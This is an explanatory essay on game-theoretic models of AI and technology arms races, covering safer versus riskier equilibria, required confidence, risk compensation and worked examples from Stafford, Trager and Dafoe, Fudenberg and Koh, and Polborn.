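# Minimum-risk and maximum-risk equilibria in AI arms races, and why rivals can fail to coordinate on the safer one

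## What it means for a race to have a safer and a riskier equilibrium

In a technology race, states or companies compete to be first with a new technology. AI safety researchers worry about races in which careless development by any one competitor can cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the winner. Since the mid-2010s, economists and political scientists have modeled such races using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

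Competitors in a race face a safety-performance tradeoff, a choice between a version of the technology that is more likely to win and one that is less likely to cause a disaster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) give a Cold War example in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on races between states. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded, so that they could respond even if communications broke down. He knew that the order also made an unintended nuclear war more likely.

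How severe the tradeoff is depends on what winning and losing are worth. One influence is decisiveness, or how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Another influence is enmity, or how bad a rival's win is for a player, on a scale where a shared disaster counts as 1.

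The disaster risk of a race is the probability that it ends in a disaster, which depends on how all the players behave. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium can still be bad for every player, and a race can have several. The minimum-risk equilibrium is the one with the lowest disaster risk, and the maximum-risk equilibrium is the one with the highest. The risk gap is the difference between their disaster risks.

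### A race with two players and two choices

Suppose two rivals each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and taking the risk. The table gives invented payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell. The payoffs include the harm each player expects from a disaster.

| | Rival is restrained | Rival takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Taking the risk | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

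Let the disaster risk be 5% if both are restrained and 30% if both take the risk.

Mutual restraint is an equilibrium because a player that abandons it alone gets 3 instead of 4. The better chance of winning does not make up for the extra danger. Mutual risk-taking is also an equilibrium, since a player that turns cautious alone falls from 2 to 0 because it concedes the race and still faces the danger its rival creates. Mutual restraint is the minimum-risk equilibrium, with a risk of 5%, and mutual risk-taking is the maximum-risk equilibrium, with a risk of 30%, so the risk gap is 25 percentage points. The players, technology and payoffs are the same in both, so the gap is due entirely to what each player expects the other to do.

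(Strictly there is a third equilibrium, in which both players choose at random and show restraint two times in three. Its disaster risk falls between 5% and 30% so long as a lone risk-taker is more dangerous than none and less dangerous than two, so it leaves the gap alone. Stafford and colleagues leave random strategies out of their analysis.)

If a player believes the rival will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint brings the player 4*p* on average, and taking the risk brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is at least two thirds. This threshold is the required confidence. A player who thinks the rival is 60% likely to hold back expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from taking the risk, so the player takes the risk. Two such players end up with a 30% chance of disaster, although both wanted the safer outcome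 and each thought the other would probably choose it.

### When the safer equilibrium disappears

If the lone risk-taker's payoff rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, taking the risk is better whatever the rival does. It yields 5 rather than 4 against a restrained rival, and 2 rather than 0 against a risk-taking one. No level of confidence in the rival's restraint is therefore enough to make restraint the better choice. Mutual restraint would still give each player 4 instead of 2, but it is no longer an equilibrium. The only remaining equilibrium is mutual risk-taking, with a disaster risk of 30%, so the risk gap is zero.

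This game is the prisoner's dilemma. Its name comes from a story by the mathematician Albert Tucker, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept silent. The version with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0 is an assurance game, or stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains that some critics think the prisoner's dilemma is a poor model of how cooperation fails among rational agents, because cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game and the problem would therefore have no solution. In the stag hunt, cooperation is difficult but possible.

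People often confuse the prisoner's dilemma with the assurance game, because in both an observer sees two rivals taking a risk that neither wants both to take. But the two games need different remedies. The prisoner's dilemma has no safer equilibrium, so an agreement to hold back needs enforcement, because each side would gain by breaking it even if certain that the other would keep it. In the assurance game, a safer equilibrium exists and the players have failed to reach it. An agreement then needs no penalties, but each side needs reason to trust that the other will hold back and that the other trusts it to do the same.

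A player can supply those grounds by moving first and in plain view. Once one player in the assurance game has shown restraint, the other does best to show restraint too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3. The first player can foresee this, and so should begin with restraint. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a stag hunt where the hunters move in turn as being of little interest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival does best to answer the same opening move by racing, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. The remedy also assumes that the first mover cannot go back on its restraint, which is a strong assumption about a company that has paused a training run.

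Enforcement can make mutual restraint an equilibrium without ruling out mutual risk-taking. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if an outside authority fines any player that takes the risk 1.2, the lone risk-taker's payoff falls from 5 to 3.8. That is below the 4 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. But two risk-takers still get 0.8 each, more than the 0 that a player gets by being restrained alone, so mutual risk-taking remains an equilibrium. The fine has turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game with a required confidence of 80%. Only a fine above 2 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does.

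Players who meet repeatedly can also punish each other without an outside authority. Suppose both show restraint until one takes the risk, and the other then takes it in every later round. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the player who takes the risk first gains 1 once and then loses 2 in each later round. Restraint is worth maintaining if the chance of another round is always at least one third. John Nash pointed out in the 1950s that this strategy is an equilibrium when the game has no fixed end. But a single decisive success or disaster may end a technology race, leaving no later round in which to punish anyone.

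### Why players can miss an equilibrium that both prefer

Rational players in the assurance game may not settle on mutual restraint, even though both prefer it. In 1988, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out a general theory of how players choose among equilibria, and they thought that players in the stag hunt would choose the outcome both prefer. Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and gave priority to risk dominance, another criterion from the same theory.

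In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy is the best reply for a player who thinks the rival is equally likely to choose either strategy. In the example, restraint brings an average of 2 against such a rival and taking the risk brings 2.5, so mutual risk-taking is risk-dominant. Both players still prefer mutual restraint, which gives each of them 4 rather than 2. Risk dominance can differ from this preference because it also depends on the payoffs when the players choose differently, which are 0 for the restrained player and 3 for the risk-taker.

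Required confidence carries the same information in a more useful form, since risk-taking is risk-dominant exactly when the required confidence in restraint is above one half. In general it equals

(*P* − *S*) / [(*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)],

where *R* is the payoff from mutual restraint, *P* from mutual risk-taking, *T* from taking the risk alone and *S* from being restrained alone. The loss from misplaced trust, *P* − *S*, is 2 in the example, and the loss from needless distrust, *R* − *T*, is 1. If something cushioned the fall of a player that is restrained alone, so that it got 1.5 instead of 0, the required confidence would drop from two thirds to one third. Both equilibria would still exist and the risk gap would still be 25 points, yet the safer equilibrium would be much easier to reach. A risk gap measures what is at stake in coordination and is silent on how hard the coordination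 is.

Game theorists disagree about how much talking helps players coordinate when their promises aren't binding. Robert Aumann conjectured that in some stag hunts an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do", while Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin suspected that talk would bring the players to that equilibrium. Charness (2000) tested the two views experimentally in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*. Aumann's reasoning applies to the race in the table. A player who secretly means to take the risk gets 3 if the rival is restrained and 2 if it is not, so that player wants the rival to be restrained and will promise restraint just as an honest player would.

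Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, had people play two-player games with two equilibria, one better for both players than the other. Without communication, play converged on the worse equilibrium. Communication moved play towards the better one, but its effect depended on the payoffs, and agreements were fragile when, as in the table, each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. Laboratory games differ greatly from an arms race, but the result is evidence against the idea that rivals can coordinate on safety just by openly declaring that they both prefer it.

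### The middle range

Adding a bonus *b* to the payoff from taking the risk in the assurance game, whatever the rival does, can produce any of the three possibilities (only restraint, only risk-taking, or both), depending on the value of *b*. A lone risk-taker then gets 3 + *b*, and two risk-takers get 2 + *b* each. If *b* is below −2, restraint is always the better choice, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. If *b* is above 1, taking the risk is always better, so mutual risk-taking is the only equilibrium. Between −2 and 1, both equilibria exist, and the required confidence is (2 + *b*)/3, which rises from zero at *b* = −2 to certainty at *b* = 1. With the disaster risks held at 5% and 30%, the risk gap is 25 points when both equilibria exist and zero when only one does.

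Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, derive such a range in a much richer model. Two AI firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard (a chance of disaster per unit of time) that never falls as that firm gets further above it. A disaster ends the profits of both. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate *β*. A firm that races always develops at top speed. Two firms that start level on the threshold can instead pace, which means they advance at the same speed as the threshold and run no risk of disaster.

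The result depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual hazard, which may rise. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), pacing cannot last. A firm that races for ever sets the frontier itself, so it can secure the racing payoff whatever its rival does, and that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing. If the effective hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not, because a leader facing a rival that always races gains by slowing for a while. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This range has width (1 − *g*)*β*, so it would vanish if a rival's progress did a firm no harm.

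Inside the range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead, facing a rival that will race regardless, earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit by racing at once and 0.3396 by pacing until the rival catches up. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep it racing. Pacing from the threshold carries no disaster risk, while racing forever is certain to end in disaster eventually, so the gap in risk is as large as possible. The firms accept that risk because they discount distant profits.

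Players may prefer a riskier equilibrium to the safest one. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for some values inside the range, firms whose strategies can depend on the whole history of play have an equilibrium with turns of risky development that gives both firms a strictly higher payoff than pacing. These firms would have a reason to pass over the safer outcome even if they trusted each other completely.

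Whether the actual AI race lies in such a range is disputed. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), for example, models the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Its payoffs depend on each side's capability relative to the other's and include no term for a shared disaster.

The same question arises in Stafford and colleagues' model of two states, which sometimes has several equilibria. They analyse the minimum-risk equilibrium as a best case, and acknowledge in one sentence that there may be real arms races in which "actors fail to coordinate on feasible lower-risk strategies". A footnote adds that, in their numerical computations, the gap in risk between the equilibria was widest when the incentive to give up safety for performance was in a middle range. In that range, each player refrains from the riskier choices if and only if it expects the other to do so. The paper is a draft marked as preliminary,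 and the footnote gives neither a proof of this pattern nor figures for the size of the gap.

If the pattern holds more widely, it is worth asking of any race, whether in a model, an experiment or history, whether a safer equilibrium existed, how much disaster risk it would have removed, and why the rivals did or didn't reach it. In a model, researchers can calculate the answers to the first two questions. For a real rivalry, the evidence is mostly what each side believed about the other and how much it stood to lose by being wrong.

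## Two states racing to deploy a risky technology

Stafford and colleagues built their model to find out when states deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. They point out that in most earlier models of arms races, players accumulate nothing as the race goes on. Models of patent races let players accumulate knowledge, but don't let them choose between using a risky version now and waiting for a safer one. Their model includes both accumulation and this choice, and is simple enough to work through by hand, so the risk gap can be calculated.

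### The rules of the race

Two states compete over a series of periods. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. At the start of each period, both states see both levels, then simultaneously choose whether to wait or to implement the technology. Implementing means building some version of the technology and trying to use it to gain a decisive advantage. For example, a state might mass-produce a new autonomous drone and threaten its rival with it.

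A state can implement the technology at any capability level up to its own knowledge level. In full implementation, it uses the most capable version it can build. In partial implementation, it uses a version one level lower, which it understands better. A state at level 1 has no weaker version, so it must either wait or implement fully.

An attempt can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. The chance of a disaster rises as the state gets closer to the limit of its knowledge, from δ₁ for partial implementation to δ₀ for full implementation. The chance of a harmless failure falls as the version becomes more capable, from σ₁ at level 1 to σ₂ at level 2. The table applies these rules to a single attempt when δ₁ = 0.05, δ₀ = 0.3, σ₁ = 0.5 and σ₂ = 0.05.

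| Attempt | Disaster | Harmless failure | Win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge 2, partial | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Knowledge 2, full | 30% | 5% | 65% |
| Knowledge 1, full | 30% | 50% | 20% |

If both states implement, the one using the more capable version tries first, and the other tries only if the first attempt fails harmlessly. When both use the same level, each is equally likely to go first. If the period ends with neither a winner nor a disaster, each state below level 3 moves up one level with probability α, and a new period begins.

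Level 3 stands for full mastery. A state that reaches it can neither fail nor cause a disaster, so it wins at once. If both states reach it together, each wins half the time. A state can therefore win safely by waiting until it reaches level 3, but its rival may get there first.

The winner receives 0, the loser receives −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states, and both receive −1 if there is a disaster. Enmity lies between 0 and 1, so the model covers only rivals who would rather lose than suffer the disaster. The further assumption that σ₁ − σ₂ is larger than δ₀ − δ₁ ensures that a more capable version always has a better chance of winning. With the numbers above, this keeps δ₀ below 0.5.

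### Why the authors report only the safest equilibrium

Stafford and colleagues look only for equilibria in which both states follow the same strategy, neither chooses at random, and each choice depends only on current knowledge levels, not on what either state did earlier. Economists call an equilibrium with this last property Markov-perfect. Stafford and colleagues use this kind of equilibrium to study how a race responds to changes in material conditions, such as how bad losing would be or how dangerous the technology is.

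Where several equilibria remain, the authors report the disaster risk of only the safest one, arguing that even this best case produces surprising results.

The footnote about the middle range does not list the parameter values tried. The paper refers to six appendices in an online supplement, which contain proofs and extensions of the main results, but it does not describe any of them as covering the gap. The paper does not seem to have been published in a journal. CERIS's profile of Robert Trager, *International governance of emerging technologies, diplomatic practice, institutional design, technology regulation*, lists the paper under 2022 without naming a journal, and Fudenberg and Koh still cited the 2022 draft in September 2026.

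### Two states that are level with each other

The gap is easiest to see when both states are at knowledge level 2. Unless credited to the paper, the figures from here on are not in it but follow from the model's rules. They are based on the probabilities in the table above and a rate of progress α of 0.25. Two of the paper's charts use the same values of δ₁, σ₁, σ₂ and α but vary δ₀.

Suppose both states implement at the same level, with a disaster chance of δ and a failure chance of σ per attempt. The first attempt causes a disaster with probability δ. With probability σ it fails harmlessly, and the second attempt then causes a disaster with probability δ. The risk in one period is therefore δ(1 + σ). The states face the same situation again only if both attempts fail and neither state learns anything, which has probability σ²(1 − α)². Adding up all the periods, the disaster risk is

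δ(1 + σ) / [1 − σ²(1 − α)²].

The risk is 8.7% if both states always implement partially, 31.5% if both always implement fully, and zero if both wait until one of them reaches level 3. Which of these are equilibria depends on enmity.

| Enmity | Equilibria | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.03 | Waiting | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 0.03 to 0.2 | Waiting and full (also partial from about 0.055) | 0% | 31.5% | 31.5 points |
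| 0.2 to 0.51 | Partial and full | 8.7% | 31.5% | 22.8 points |
| Above 0.51 | Full | 31.5% | 31.5% | 0 points |

In this example, as in the footnote, the gap is zero when the states mind losing very little or a great deal, and wide in between. But the middle range starts at a very low enmity. At an enmity of 0.1, a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, and two states can still end up implementing the most dangerous version available to them.

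A state can do almost nothing for safety by holding back alone. If its rival implements fully, the chance of a disaster in that period is 30% even if the state does nothing. Joining in raises that chance only to 31.5%, because whichever state attempts first will usually settle the race before the other has a turn. Joining in also cuts the chance that the rival wins in that period from 65% to 34%. A state that expects its rival to implement fully therefore competes. Both states then expect a payoff of about −0.35, whereas each could have expected −0.05 if both had waited.

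Waiting stops being an equilibrium when enmity, *e*, exceeds 0.2. If both states wait, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of −*e*/2. A state that instead tries a partial implementation accepts a 5% chance of disaster, and half the time its attempt fails and leaves it with the same even chance of winning. Its expected payoff is −0.05 − *e*/4, which is higher than −*e*/2 when *e* is above 0.2.

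Partial implementation stops being an equilibrium for a similar reason. If one state moves alone from partial to full implementation, the chance of a disaster in that period rises from 7.5% to 30%, but its rival's chance of winning in that period falls from 34% to 2%. The switch is worthwhile for that state when losing is more than 0.51 times as bad as a disaster.

The payoffs at an enmity of 0.4 are as follows, with the row player's listed first. Waiting does not appear because it is never the best reply at this enmity.

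| | Rival implements partially | Rival implements fully |
|---|---|---|
| Partial | −0.270, −0.270 | −0.568, −0.317 |
| Full | −0.317, −0.568 | −0.452, −0.452 |

This is an assurance game. Against a partial implementer, partial implementation loses less (0.270 against 0.317), and against a full implementer, full implementation loses less (0.452 against 0.568). Misplaced trust costs a state 0.116, while needless distrust costs it only 0.048. The required confidence is therefore 71%. (The table values any later periods as if both states then played the safer equilibrium. If each state instead keeps to one choice for the whole race, the required confidence changes by a percentage point at most.)

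Required confidence changes a great deal with enmity.

| Enmity | Risk gap | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.5 points | 7% |
| 0.3 | 22.8 points | 48% |
| 0.4 | 22.8 points | 71% |
| 0.5 | 22.8 points | 96% |

At an enmity of 0.1, where the safer choice is to wait, a state should wait unless it is at least 93% sure that its rival will implement fully. At 0.5, it should hold back only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. Coordination is therefore easy at 0.1 and nearly hopeless at 0.5. The paper's footnote concerns only the gap between the two equilibria, which is slightly smaller at 0.5, although rivals are far more likely to end up in the worse equilibrium there.

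The lowest risk is also a poor guide to the benefits of better relations between rivals. If enmity falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the lowest risk stays at 8.7% and the highest at 31.5%, but the required confidence halves. Stafford and colleagues recommend institutions that build trust to reduce enmity. In this part of the range, such institutions would help by making the safer equilibrium easier to reach, an effect the authors' chosen measure does not capture.

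### When one state is ahead

A race can also start with a leader at level 2 and a laggard at level 1. The coordination problem persists despite this gap, because the laggard may catch up and both states have to consider what would happen then.

With an enmity of 0.3 and the same probabilities as before, both states wait in the safer equilibrium, and if the laggard catches up, they implement partially. The risk of disaster, measured from the start of the race, is 3.7%. In the riskier equilibrium, the states would implement fully after a tie. The leader foresees this, so it implements partially straight away, hoping to win before the laggard catches up. This raises the risk to 11.1%, about three times as high.

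The laggard waits in both of these equilibria because its only version of the technology is as dangerous as the leader's best and much less likely to work. If enmity rises to 0.6, the laggard implements fully, and the leader does too so that it can try first. The risk is then 32.1%, slightly more than the 31.5% in a tie.

Stafford and colleagues prove a general result about such laggards, which applies when δ₁ is low, δ₀ is intermediate and progress is either slow enough or fast enough. The result depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, their term for 1 − σ₁, which is how often a level 1 version does anything other than fail harmlessly. If this product is high, the lowest disaster risk is greater with a leader and a laggard than with a tie. If it is intermediate, the lowest risk is greater with a tie. If it is no more than 2δ₁, the lowest risk is zero in both cases.

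The last of these cases shows what the best-case approach leaves out. In the worked example, the product is no more than 2δ₁ whenever enmity is 0.2 or less. In that range the lowest risk in a tie is zero, so a reader who saw only the lowest risk would think the race harmless, but for most of the range the highest risk is 31.5%.

The paper cautions against treating the result about laggards as a reason for other countries to help the laggard catch up, or to help the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up. It suggests that third parties may do better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both sides from deploying a particularly risky technology.

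The leader and the laggard may also be able to make a bargain. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a related model in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that such a pact can sometimes reduce the risk and be self-enforcing, meaning each side does better by keeping to it, without an outside authority to punish violations. The bargain depends on the inequality between the two states, because equals would have nothing to trade.

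### When safer technology makes the race more dangerous

When an activity becomes safer, people sometimes take more risks, a response called risk compensation. It differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm. Modeling Cooperation, a group that has worked with Trager on models of AI competition, gives seatbelts and bicycle helmets as everyday examples. The group says that in most such cases, riskier behaviour cancels only part of the safety measure's benefit.

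In the two-state model, making the technology safer can lead the states to take so much more risk that the overall danger rises. In the next table, the danger of full implementation falls step by step, while enmity stays at 0.3 and the two states remain evenly matched.

| Disaster chance of one full attempt (δ₀) | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 8.7% | 42.1% | 26% |
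| 30% | 8.7% | 31.5% | 48% |
| 22% | 8.7% | 23.1% | 91% |
| 20% | 21.0% | 21.0% | No safer equilibrium |
| 8% | 8.4% | 8.4% | No safer equilibrium |

When δ₀ falls from 22% to 20%, partial implementation stops being an equilibrium. Full implementation is then safe enough that a state would choose it even if it were sure its rival would hold back. The lowest disaster risk in equilibrium jumps from 8.7% to 21.0%, although the technology has improved. To bring the risk back to 8.7%, researchers would have to reduce δ₀ to about 8%.

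The highest risk, by contrast, falls from 23.1% to 21.0%. Two states already implementing fully cannot respond to a safer technology by taking a bigger risk, so they get the whole benefit. Whether the safety improvement does harm therefore depends on which equilibrium the states were in beforehand. Since the safer equilibrium required 91% confidence when δ₀ was 22%, many pairs of rivals would not have been in it.

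The improvement also makes the safer equilibrium more fragile well before eliminating it. As δ₀ falls from 40% to 22%, the lowest risk doesn't change, but the required confidence climbs from 26% to 91%. A state loses less by abandoning restraint as δ₀ falls, so it needs to be surer that its rival will show restraint.

Stafford and colleagues prove that whenever δ₁ is low enough and σ₁ is in an intermediate range, the lowest risk in a tie rises with δ₀ up to a threshold, drops abruptly there and is constant afterwards. Their two charts, one for an enmity of 0.3 and the other for 0.6, show a similar pattern in races that begin with a leader and a laggard.

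At an enmity of 0.3, if δ₀ is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both states to implement fully at every stage, and the lowest risk rises with δ₀ to about 18%. Between about 17% and 20%, there is an equilibrium in which the laggard waits, and the lowest risk drops to 9–10%. Above about 20%, the leader can wait as well because it no longer fears full implementation after a tie, and the lowest risk falls to 3.7%.

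At an enmity of 0.6, the states tolerate a more dangerous technology before holding back. The lowest risk peaks at about 33%, when δ₀ is about 31%. Even at the highest values of δ₀, the leader still implements partially, so the lowest risk settles at 8.1% rather than 3.7%. In the model, greater enmity never reduces the lowest risk, but it makes safety research more likely to help, because bitter rivals implement fully over a wider range of δ₀, where they cannot add more risk.

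The paper concludes that researchers should, in some situations, hold back a small safety improvement until they can make powerful versions much safer. In others, they may do more good by working on the less capable version, so that states choose it over the riskier one.

The second suggestion helps only partly in the example. Suppose δ₀ is 20%, so that no safer equilibrium exists. If researchers cut δ₁, the disaster chance of a partial attempt, from 5% to 4%, partial implementation becomes an equilibrium again, and the lowest risk falls from 21.0% to 7.0%. But the required confidence is 96%, so few rivals would reach this equilibrium. Cutting δ₁ to 2% lowers the required confidence to 76%, which is still demanding.

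*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) introduces a web app for exploring a related model of competition between AI developers. It describes a hypothetical case in which AI safety researchers discover how to align many AI systems with human values, with little loss of performance, and tell every company and government. Some years later, the systems in use are as dangerous as before. Risk compensation could explain this, since developers may have used the discovery to build more capable systems at the old level of risk.

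In the app's model, safety improvements reliably reduce risk once developers reach what Modeling Cooperation calls a performance boundary, beyond which further performance is prohibitively expensive. Developers who care little about safety are already at the boundary, so they cannot convert extra safety into performance. Careful developers are some way below it, so for them a small safety improvement may not reduce risk. Full implementation is the equivalent limit in Stafford and colleagues' model, where cutting δ₀ is certain to reduce the lowest risk only if the states already implement fully at every stage.

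The two models suggest different answers to how often safety research causes a net increase in risk. Modeling Cooperation says this requires two restrictive assumptions, a safety improvement that applies at every level of performance and a particular formula for who wins, and considers it highly unlikely in practice. In the model of two states, an increase is easy to produce, largely because the states have so few choices. A state at level 2 can accept only a 5% or a 20% chance of disaster, so a slight change in its incentives can quadruple the danger of its attempt. A developer who could adjust its risk gradually would probably respond to a slight change with a slight adjustment. It is therefore safer to predict that riskier behavior will offset only part of the benefit of safety research, though a net increase in risk is possible in races where the options really are far apart.

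### How much depends on the assumptions

The riskier equilibrium persists largely because of the first-shot rule. A state that expects a reckless attempt from its rival can often pre-empt it by making an equally reckless attempt first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two AI firms, a high enough hazard rules out universal racing. Here, when the states are tied and enmity is 0.3, no permitted value of δ₀ rules it out. Full implementation is still an equilibrium as δ₀ approaches 50%, when the disaster risk approaches 53%.

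Stafford and colleagues expect their results to hold even if a state's attempt could cause a disaster after its rival had won. The middle range does survive this change, but it becomes much narrower. Suppose each attempt carries its own independent chance of disaster, and δ₀ is again 30%. Two states that both implement fully now face a 51% chance of disaster in a single period, compared with 30% if one of them waits, so joining a reckless rival now adds substantial risk. Full implementation is an equilibrium only above an enmity of about 0.46, and partial implementation only up to about 0.55. Between those values, the gap in risk between the two equilibria is 39.7 points, wider than before. Below an enmity of 0.46, the only gap is 11.3 points, between waiting and partial implementation, which are both equilibria when enmity is between 0.13 and 0.2. How commonly rivals face a choice between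 a safe and a disastrous equilibrium therefore depends on whether one side's victory prevents the other's accident. It might if the technology is a weapon that settles a conflict at once, but victory would do less to prevent a pathogen from escaping the loser's laboratory.

The ban on strategies that depend on past behaviour has the opposite effect, since it rules out safer outcomes. Under the original rules, with an enmity of 0.3 and a δ₀ of 30%, waiting is not an equilibrium, because a state gains by trying a partial implementation. But suppose both states wait, with the understanding that if either makes a failed attempt, both will implement fully from then on. A state that tries partial implementation then has an expected payoff of −0.200, compared with −0.150 if it keeps waiting. Waiting is now an equilibrium, and the lowest equilibrium risk falls from 8.7% to zero. The same threat works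 at any enmity up to about 0.47. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that the threat of future racing can give firms a reason to hold back now.

The threat deters partial implementation because a partial attempt fails half the time and leaves the rival able to respond. It would do little to deter full implementation, which usually settles the race. States that rely on the threat must also be able to detect each other's failed attempts, but a failed cyberattack, for instance, may go unnoticed.

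The model depends on each state always knowing its rival's knowledge level. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm's internal capabilities remain hidden until it deploys them. The longer these stay hidden, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder restraint is to sustain. States that conceal their weapons programmes might therefore have fewer safe equilibria than in the model, and less reason to trust each other.

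Stafford and colleagues test some of their other assumptions in extensions. They let a disaster harm only the state that causes it, remove the perfectly safe third level, and add more competitors. Their main results, on risk compensation and on laggards, largely hold in each case. But those results concern the lowest risk, so they do not show that the gap between equilibria is equally robust. Stafford and colleagues leave asymmetric and random strategies for future research. They also treat the speed of progress as fixed, so a state cannot respond to a rival by spending more on research.

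Knowledge and capability also come in whole steps, so the risk in the worked example jumps between 0%, 8.7% and 31.5%. Governments and companies can often relax safeguards gradually, and the pattern of equilibria can differ when rivals choose how far to relax them.

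## Rivals who each choose how far to loosen safeguards

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models a race in which rivals can relax their safeguards by any amount. Two or more players each develop a variant of the same technology and simultaneously choose how loose their safeguards will be. Looseness could mean how much an AI system may do on its own, or the size of an atomic bomb's explosion.

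Technology with looser safeguards is stronger, but there may be a critical level of looseness that causes a disaster for every player. This level is the same for everyone and nobody knows where it is, so the risk of disaster depends only on the player with the loosest safeguards. Polborn's historical example is the worry among physicists in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If this had been physically possible, a large enough bomb would have done it no matter who built it.

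If no disaster happens, a player's chance of winning is its looseness raised to the power α, divided by the sum of that quantity over all players. The exponent α measures decisiveness, or how strongly an advantage in looseness affects the chance of winning. With two players and an α of 3, a player whose looseness is 10% higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time. With an α of 30, it wins 95% of the time.

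A loser who survives gets 0, everyone gets −1 in a disaster, and the winner gets a prize, which can be worth more to some players than to others. A player with a prize of 0.1 would gain a tenth as much from winning as it would lose in a disaster. That corresponds to an enmity of about 0.09, so these rivals are much less hostile than most in the two-state model's worked examples.

### Why everyone ends up equally loose

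The player with the loosest safeguards sets the disaster risk, so a player with tighter safeguards can loosen them to the same level without raising that risk. Doing so raises its chance of winning, so it will loosen them at least that far. In any equilibrium where no player chooses at random, all players therefore have equally loose safeguards, even if they value the prize very differently.

There is therefore always an equilibrium in which every player loosens its safeguards as far as possible. A player that tightened its safeguards alone would lose ground in the race without making anyone safer. This is true however small the prize is and however much everyone fears the disaster.

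A safer common level of loosening is an equilibrium only if no player gains by loosening further. Loosening further adds the same danger for everyone, but the better odds of winning are worth most to the player with the largest prize. If that player has no reason to loosen further, nobody else does either, so that player's incentives alone determine which common levels are equilibria.

For example, in the linear case below, two players who both value the prize at 0.1 can hold the disaster risk to 6.7% when α is 3. If one of them values it at 0.3, the lowest stable risk is 16.4%, and making the less keen player more cautious would not change it. In this model, better relations reduce this risk only if they change how the keenest player feels about losing.

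Polborn assumes that loosening safeguards has no direct cost. If looseness stood for investment, which costs money, players who cared much less about winning might choose a lower level than the player who cared most. If the extra investment were expensive enough, high decisiveness would also no longer guarantee maximal looseness.

### The safest equilibrium in a linear example

In Polborn's numerical example, disaster risk rises in proportion to looseness. Take two players at the same level, each with a prize of 0.1, and call the disaster risk at that level *r*. If one player loosens its safeguards by a small proportion *s*, two things change:

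- Its chance of winning rises by α*s*/4. The prize is worth 0.1 and matters only if there is no disaster, so this is worth 0.1 × (1 − *r*) × α*s*/4.
- The disaster risk rises by *rs*. A disaster costs the player 1, plus the 0.05 that it could otherwise expect from an even chance of the prize, so the added danger costs it 1.05*rs*.

The level is stable if the cost is at least as large as the gain, which simplifies to

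*r* / (1 − *r*) ≥ α / 42.

The two sides are equal at the safest equilibrium, so the disaster risk there is α/(α + 42). Every looser level, up to the maximum, is also an equilibrium.

Polborn doesn't fix the risk at maximal looseness. If it is 60%, the risk gap is as follows.

| Decisiveness (α) | Chance of winning if 10% looser | Lowest risk | Highest risk | Risk gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 6.7% | 60% | 53 points |
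| 10 | 72% | 19.2% | 60% | 41 points |
| 30 | 95% | 41.7% | 60% | 18 points |
| 50 | 99% | 54.3% | 60% | 6 points |
| 63 or more | Nearly 100% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The prize would have to be ten times larger for these players to care as much about winning as about avoiding the disaster. Yet if α is 63 or more, the only equilibrium is the most dangerous outcome available. A larger prize has a similar effect. With α at 3, raising the prize from 0.1 to 1 increases the lowest risk from 6.7% to 33.3% and halves the gap.

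The gap is widest when players have the least incentive to trade safety for performance, and it narrows steadily as that incentive grows. In the two-state model, by contrast, the gap is widest when the incentive is moderate. In both models, strong incentives eliminate the safer equilibrium.

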